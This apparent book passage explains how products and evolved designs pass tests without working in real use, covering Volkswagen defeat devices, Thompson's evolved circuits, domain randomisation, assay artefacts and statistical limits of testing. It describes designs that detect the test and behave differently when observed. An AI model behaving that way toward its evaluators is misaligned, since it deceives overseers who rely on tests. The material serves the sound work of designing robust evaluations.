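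ICCT's *VW defeat devices* reports that changing several conditions together raised NOx to as much as 20 times the limit in tests of the C200 and a C180. The suspected causes included less exhaust recirculation in cool air and a urea system that became less effective some time after the engine started. Their effects seemed to add up, so changing all the conditions at once gives the clearest warning.

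If testers varied the test in the same few ways every time, those variations would soon become another standard test. ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* lists three known types of defeat device (those that recognise the test cycle, sense cold air or sense a hot restart) and argues that screening only for these would be a mistake.

Surprise tests lose some of the fairness of fixed ones. An authority can reduce this problem by publishing the range of possible conditions and keeping secret only which of them it draws. For example, the American crash-test institute could have tossed a coin to decide which side of each car to hit. A car reinforced only on the driver's side would then have been hit on its weak side about half the time, and the institute would not have had to crash any more cars. The toss would have to come after the manufacturer had finished the design.

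### How many variants are enough?

Suppose a design passes only if some condition is present, and that the condition is present in a share $p$ of all possible test variants. If a laboratory draws $n$ variants independently, the design passes all of them with probability

$$P(\text{pass all}) = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.8$, the design fails a single test one time in five. If there are ten variants, it passes them all about 11% of the time, and if there are twenty, about 1%.

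| Share of variants with the condition | Passes 1 variant | Passes 10 | Passes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 36% |

The last row shows why small variations in the test help little. If 95% of variants still contain what the design relies on to pass, the laboratory has to run 90 of them to bring its chance of passing them all below 1%.

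Every extra variant also gives a good design another chance to fail by accident. A design that passes each variant 98% of the time passes all twenty only 67% of the time. If the laboratory allows one failure in twenty, the good design passes 94% of the time, and the design with $p = 0.8$ passes 7% of the time. Allowing one failure is probably a better rule, though it lets through more bad designs.

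Adding variants helps only if some of them lack the condition the design relies on. If a laboratory varies the speed, temperature and load but always uses rollers, a car that detects the test by its steering wheel staying still has $p = 1$ and passes twenty variants as easily as one.

A laboratory usually can't be certain that it has avoided such a shared cue. If there is a chance $r$ that every variant contains the condition, the probability of passing becomes

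$$r + (1-r)\,p^n.$$

With $r = 0.1$ and $p = 0.8$, this is 11% for twenty variants, and adding more variants cannot bring it below 10%. One test on a track would be more likely to catch the steering device than a hundred new cycles on the rollers.

A large search also weakens the protection. If an optimiser submits 1,000 designs that each have probability $p = 0.8$ of passing any one variant, about 12 will pass all of twenty variants by luck. Testing those 12 on twenty new variants would remove nearly all of them.

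### One circuit on several chips

Thompson planned to score candidates on about ten chips so that his tone circuit would no longer depend on one patch of silicon. The chips would come from separate manufacturing batches to make them as different as possible. Electric heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and the chips' supply voltages would also vary. Each candidate would run on all the chips at once, so the search would need more equipment but no more time. He warned that success was "not certain", because the chips couldn't cover every combination of conditions.

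In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), Thompson listed what affected the tone circuit, including temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, nearby electronics and position on the chip. He then held five chips at the limits of these conditions and let the final population from the first experiment evolve further. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

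In a later experiment, described in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell again scored circuits under a range of conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the search could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock. No simulation had reproduced the original tone circuit, but according to Gordon and Bentley, a digital simulation of the new one behaved exactly like the real circuit.

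The evolved design probably used the clock because it keeps the same time for every chip, whereas gate delays differ between chips. A search that tests on only one chip favors neither, but a search that also scores robustness favors the clock. Thompson and Layzell had both added the clock and varied the conditions since the first tone experiment, so the result doesn't show that varied conditions alone would have been enough.

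Varied tests can also fail to produce a general design. Gordon and Bentley describe an attempt by Miller and Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, a task with only 64 possible inputs. Miller and Thomson scored the circuits on a new random subset of the inputs in every generation, but no circuit evolved that was right for all 64. Gordon and Bentley suggest that the search had little memory, so a change that helped with one subset could undo what had helped with the last. Thompson's plan reduces this risk because every candidate has to work on all the chips at once.

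### Randomising whatever a design should not rely on

Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, worked on a closely related problem. He evolved robot controllers in simulation, where they can come to depend on features that exist only in the program. Every simulation has such features, because its programmer has to fill the gaps between the parts that represent reality.

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed randomly varying the parts of a simulation that don't represent reality, so widely between trials that a controller can succeed reliably only by ignoring them. He also proposed varying the parts that do represent reality, but only slightly, so that the controller can tolerate their errors.

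The variation has to happen between trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and his colleagues added extra noise to every trial. Because the noise was always present, controllers evolved that relied on it, and they failed badly on the real robot.

Jakobi tried the method on a robot 5.8 cm wide that had to drive down a corridor, notice a light on one side, and turn to that side at a T-junction. His simulation represented the junction by moving the robot, after a set distance, into the middle of a second corridor at a right angle to the first. This put a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze would have an opening. Jakobi therefore randomised the sensor readings from that part of the wall in each trial, making them high, low or erratic. He also varied the width and length of the corridor, the length of the lit section and the robot's starting angle.

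The search took about four hours on a workstation, and the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken over 17 months. Jakobi then ran one evolved controller 60 times in real mazes of three widths, and it turned the correct way every time. The narrowest maze was 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors were all at least 13 cm wide.

Jakobi made a harder comparison with a second robot, which had to steer towards a white triangle and avoid a white square. Colleagues had evolved controllers for it on the real machine. These were about 80% reliable in the right lighting, but failed if someone opened the blinds. Controllers from Jakobi's simulation, which randomised the brightness of the surroundings, worked robustly under lamps that flashed at different rates. In this case, a crude but varied simulation produced more robust controllers than a real test with fixed lighting.

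The method has two limits. Too much variation can stop any good controller from evolving, and the programmer has to identify the fillers before randomising them. Jakobi writes that fillers can be "quite subtle and hard to spot". An overlooked filler stays the same in every trial, like a cue that all test variants share.

Robot researchers now call the approach domain randomisation. *Quantifying the Transferability of Sim-to-Real Control Policies* credits Jakobi and his colleagues with the first method for transferring controllers from simulation to reality. In the notation used for the heater, the training program looks for the design $x$ with the highest value of

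$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\,[\,q(x,c)\,],$$

where it draws the conditions $c$ from a deliberately wide distribution $p$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that randomising appearance and physics in this way underlies much of the transfer from simulation to real robots. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a robot simulator with the method built in.

An experiment in *GzDRL* (2026) shows both a drawback and a benefit of varying the setup. The researchers trained two controllers to balance a pole on a flying drone. One always trained with the same drone, while the other trained with a drone whose mass, inertia and motor response they changed by up to 10% every ten attempts.

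| Controller | Average score in training | Average score on 1,000 varied drones |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed drone | 428 | 440 |
| Varied drone | 398 | 643 |

Someone who compared only the training scores would have picked the wrong controller. Both columns come from simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how either controller would fly a real drone. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) notes that too much randomisation can make a controller transfer less successfully to a real robot. One solution is to start with a narrow range of randomisation and widen it whenever the controller does well enough.

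### A second measurement on another principle

Varying the conditions doesn't help when the fault is in the measuring method. A compound that protects firefly luciferase will make cells glow at any temperature and in any order of testing. The remedy is a second assay (a laboratory test for a biological or chemical effect) that shares no part with the first. Auld and colleagues partly did this by replacing the firefly enzyme with one from a sea pansy. An assay that measures the repaired protein directly would be more independent, because it needs no luciferase.

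A second assay can greatly increase the share of real hits. In the earlier example, the library had 800 luciferase inhibitors and ten compounds that really cause read-through, all equally bright. If the second assay passes 1% of the inhibitors and 90% of the real compounds, about 8 inhibitors and 9 real compounds remain, and the share of real ones rises from 1% to 53%. However, this requires a second set of experiments and rejects one of the real compounds.

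Chemists have to use the second assay sparingly to keep this advantage. If they make thousands of variants and select them by both readings, they may find compounds that interfere with both assays.

Researchers can add a step to remove peptides that stick to the dish. They first pour the phages into a dish without the target, throw away those that stick, and use only the rest. Some good peptides also bind weakly to plastic, and this step may remove them. Researchers can also attach the target to plastic in one round and to magnetic beads in the next, so that phages that bind only to plastic are lost in the bead round.

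Repeating a test in another laboratory changes the instruments, the staff and the electrical surroundings. This would probably have exposed Layzell's radio if the second laboratory had no computers nearby. But a laboratory that follows the same protocol uses the same kind of dish and the same firefly enzyme, so it is likely to reproduce those two errors.

### Making the manufacturer declare how it works

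Since 2016, manufacturers in the EU have had to declare their auxiliary emission strategies, which are settings that change or switch off part of the emission control outside the regulated conditions of the road test. The European Commission's *Manipulating vehicle emissions* (2023) reports that the Commission had found no evidence of a defeat device since 2020.

The evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because the Joint Research Centre's laboratories had tested only about 120 cars by then. The road test also became mandatory during the same period, so nobody can tell how much the declarations contributed.

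The duty to declare helps even if a dishonest manufacturer leaves a device out, because an authority that finds an undeclared setting can act on the omission without first proving what the setting was for. The authority can also ask for the engineering reason behind each declared setting. Van Mensch and colleagues want manufacturers to give clear justification and evidence whenever a car partly or fully deactivates its emission control.

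Access to source code would help more, since an inspector could look for code that compares the car's driving with a test cycle. The inspector would also need the calibration settings, which can turn the same detection logic on or off, as in the Volkswagen Amarok. The authority would then have to check that the cars on sale run the code it inspected. These checks require scarce specialists, and manufacturers have legitimate trade secrets to protect.

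Disclosure works best against designs that detect the test, because the mechanism that switches their behavior has to exist somewhere in the design. It can also reveal special instructions to laboratories, like those for the dishwasher with the removable rack. It would not have exposed the evolved radio, because Layzell already had the complete wiring and the problem was the signals it picked up.

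### Buying the specimens

A manufacturer that supplies its own specimens can exploit the test setup by picking the best one or preparing it specially, so that the tested product differs from what customers get. The authority can counter this by taking products from the market. According to the Joint Research Centre, EU market surveillance rules require the member states and the Commission to test cars already in use and check that they still meet the requirements the original prototype had to meet for approval.

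The authority has to pay for the products it tests, and a small sample can miss a problem. If one in five units on sale is faulty, three random specimens will all be sound about half the time ($0.8^3 = 51\%$). Software updates can also change a car after the authority has tested it.

Buying the test specimens from ordinary shops doesn't help if every unit contains the switch, since a Volkswagen from any showroom would have recognised the official cycle. With evolved circuits, however, testing even one more specimen can decide the result, as it did for the oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved.

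### Which remedy works against which route

| Remedy | Detecting | Exploiting the setup | Overfitting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in real use | Strong, but published boundaries can be cues | Strong | Strong within the boundaries | Less repeatable results |
| Varying the test | Strong if the cue varies | Strong if the helpful part of the setup varies | Strong over the range tested | More tests, and some good designs fail |
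| Independent measurement | Weak | Strong if the methods share no weakness | Weak | A second method |
| Disclosure | Moderate | Weak, except for special instructions | Moderate | Specialists and trade secrets |
| Specimens from the market | None | Strong against special specimens only | None | Purchases and repeat tests |

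## Can a physical test replace understanding of the design?

A laboratory can test a circuit without knowing how it works, and the result doesn't depend on the designer's honesty. That makes testing attractive for designs that nobody can understand, such as Thompson's tone circuit or the irregular radio chips from Princeton's AI system. For some products, it is reasonable to use such a design if it passes. But a test can miss failures that are very rare or begin late, and a design may behave differently when tested than in use.

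### The argument from aspirin

Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses this to defend medical AI systems whose reasoning nobody can trace. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and lithium has stabilised moods for half a century, "yet why it works remains uncertain". According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), London concludes that accuracy should take priority when it conflicts with interpretability, because less accurate systems lead to worse results for patients. The same paper quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol as saying we "already accept black boxes in medicine".

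*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls the comparison with drugs misguided. It argues that different medical tools already require different levels of understanding, and that research into why treatments work should continue. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* adds that patients want to make decisions based on their own values, and that people whom a machine treats differently have an interest in knowing why. But it concedes that if only medical outcomes matter, opacity doesn't set AI apart from the rest of medicine. Outcomes are nearly all that matters for a gearbox or an antenna, so London's argument is in one way stronger there than in medicine.

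The comparison with aspirin is also weak because the evidence for aspirin is of a different kind. Doctors gave it for decades to the people it was meant for, and a tablet can't respond to being in a trial. A circuit evolved by an automatic search on a laboratory bench may have passed only a short test there, and the search kept it because of its score.

### What 300 passes prove

Suppose engineers draw test conditions at random from real use, and each trial ends in a clear pass or failure. If a design fails in a share $F$ of uses, it passes $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-F)^n$. A design that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 trials in a row, so a laboratory that requires 300 straight passes has less than a 5% chance of accepting a design this bad or worse. Equivalently, 300 passes without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

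Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, use the same reasoning. The number of passes needed to show a failure rate of at most $F$ with confidence $C$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)},$$

which is roughly $3/F$ when $C$ is 95%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
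| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The calculation doesn't depend on how the design works or who made it, so the bound is the same for a textbook circuit and for one its own designer doesn't understand.

The design must be final before the laboratory randomly selects the test conditions, and earlier failures must count against later submissions. A maker who can keep resubmitting designs that fail 1% of the time has about an even chance of getting one through in 14 attempts.

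The bound also assumes that the design behaves in use as it did in the trials. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes the assumption as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A design that recognises its test violates this. Let $\lambda$ be the share of real use that the design can't tell apart from the test, $F_T$ its failure rate there, and $F_O$ its failure rate in all other use. Its overall failure rate is

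$$F = \lambda F_T + (1-\lambda)F_O.$$

The trials limit only $F_T$, and $F_O$ could be as high as 100%. So 300 passes guarantee an overall failure rate of at most 11% if $\lambda$ is 90%, and at most 95% if $\lambda$ is 5%. If every trial takes place on rollers and the car can sense the rollers, $\lambda$ is zero, and even three million passes would provide no evidence about how the car performs on the road.

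### Failures too rare to wait for

American safety standards for cars didn't address automated driving when Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) wrote about them. They point out that a self-driving car could meet every standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". Driving the car in traffic is a much better test, since it samples real use. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such a test would take, using the American rates for 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The years in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph (40 km/h).

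| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

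The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Small improvements are the hardest to show. Showing that a car has a death rate only 5% lower than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. A single death would raise the smallest figure for deaths from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It says its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. These are the company's own figures, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that IIHS, the insurers' institute, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in a study of 50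 million Waymo miles.

So the driving results are clear for injuries, partly because the improvement is far larger than 20%, but not for deaths. Clubic notes that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. The robotaxi may not have been at fault, but the death rate for human drivers includes such crashes too.

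Waymo also collected this evidence after putting the cars into service. It decides whether to release a version based on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. It describes the crash statistics as "post-deployment validation" of that process, and uses them to check a judgement its engineers had already made on other grounds.

Aircraft controls have to be far more reliable than this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of only $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would average $10^{10}$ hours between failures. The expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one specimen on test and 114 years with 10,000, and budgets rarely allow more than ten specimens.

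Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined two ways to avoid this problem. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the line reached the required rate with the removal of the 23rd bug, but finding that bug would take about 340,000 years.

The other is to have several teams write the software separately and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails on one flight in 100,000. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three flights in ten billion, which is good enough. But if all three share a weakness that makes them fail together on one flight in ten million, the system fails at least a hundred times too often. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at this level, because ruling out such rare joint failures takes as long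 as testing the whole system.

They do allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each trial takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The exception doesn't apply to flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

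### Failures that begin late

During the search that produced the tone circuit, each candidate had to work correctly for only five seconds at a time. Thompson and Layzell warn that a circuit can do well throughout such a trial and change much later. Heat, electrical noise and ageing components can alter its behaviour. Its own dynamics alone can also make even a simple circuit suddenly behave differently after running normally for a long time, possibly for good. Short trials can't distinguish such a circuit from a stable one.

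Testing more specimens at once doesn't reveal faults that appear only after the test period. Running a hundred circuits for a month provides a hundred circuit-months of evidence, which is useful if failures are equally likely at any age, but it provides no evidence about a fault that starts in the second year. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat, but to convert weeks at high temperature into years of normal use, they have to understand the design well enough to know which parts wear out and how heat affects them.

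How much of a design people need to understand depends on which failure they are worried about. Thompson and Layzell never fully explained how the tone circuit measures time, but they found that its gates settle into a fixed state every time the input goes high. With the two tones in the task, this happens at least a thousand times a second, so any slow build-up in the gates' activity has less than a millisecond to develop before the next pulse clears it. They concluded that sudden long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely.

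This argument is incomplete because whatever records the length of a pulse does so while the gates are static. The pulse therefore doesn't reset it, and it could in principle drift slowly. The reset doesn't prevent ageing either. Even so, a partial analysis made one kind of late failure much less plausible, which a five-second trial could not do.

Thompson and Layzell also suggest surrounding an unusual circuit with a simpler mechanism that detects failures and resets it. Engineers might be able to verify that mechanism formally, even if they don't understand the circuit inside. The mechanism only helps with failures it can detect, and a steady wrong answer is harder to detect than a flickering output.

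### Reading the design

Contag and colleagues took a harsher view of testing from outside after studying Volkswagen's software. They write that a defeat device that "tests for the tester" can easily get around such testing, and that discovering one during a test is nearly impossible. Regulators therefore have to rely on heavy fines. A fine deters a calculating company only if it exceeds the profit from cheating divided by the chance of being caught, so with a 10% chance it has to be more than ten times the profit. Fines don't deter an evolutionary search, which can produce a similar device without accounting for the risk of being caught.

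The alternative is to inspect the design, but Contag and colleagues concede that verifying complex software is "a difficult problem in its own right". An expensive car can have more than 70 control units and 100 million lines of code. Software verification usually looks for mistakes, but here someone may have deliberately hidden what the inspector is looking for.

Inspectors can also miss mechanisms they don't know about. The researchers' firmware search, for example, would have missed a simple timer, and even in some of the software it flagged, they couldn't match every stored band to a known test cycle. For evolved hardware, a complete wiring diagram may not be enough, since the tone circuit measures time using an effect that doesn't appear in its diagram.

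Still, testing a design and reading it can each reveal problems that the other misses. A test can reveal a failure whatever its cause, but only under the conditions tried. An inspector reading the design can find a branch that no test has triggered, if they recognise it. The two work best together, because an inspector who finds a 1,600-second limit in the code knows to run the engine for longer than that.

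An inspector can sometimes rule out test detection while understanding very little of the design. For a bent-wire antenna, seeing that it has no sensor or switch is enough, and the inspector doesn't need to know why those particular bends work.

### When a test can carry most of the weight

Suppose an evolutionary search has designed a controller for a household fan that nobody understands. If the controller fails, the fan stops and the owner gets a new one. Failures are cheap and reversible, so a failure rate of 1% a month may be acceptable, and 300 month-long trials can establish that rate.

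The trials should take place in randomly chosen homes, where the fan will have to work. A laboratory bench would give the controller something to recognise or depend on. The search must not have scored its candidates in those homes, and neither the search nor the maker should be able to use the results to try again there. Otherwise the 300 passes could reflect only tuning to those 300 homes.

The maker can then sell the fans in stages and keep monitoring them. If 3,000 fans run for a month without a serious fault, the monthly rate of such faults is probably below 0.1%, which the first 300 could not have shown. The oldest fans also give some warning of faults that come with age, though not of a fault that appears in every unit on the same date. Kalra and Paddock recommend something similar for self-driving cars, with pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in, though they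 expect some uncertainty to remain.

Monitoring requires someone to measure the right thing. The owner of a fan notices when it stops, but a driver can't tell how much NOx a diesel emits. Volkswagen's diesels were on American roads for years before anyone measured their NOx emissions there.

A flight-control computer doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because its failures can kill everyone on board. Releasing it gradually would mean waiting for crashes. Its engineers need to understand the design well enough to argue that dangerous failures won't happen, or to enclose it in a simpler system that they understand.
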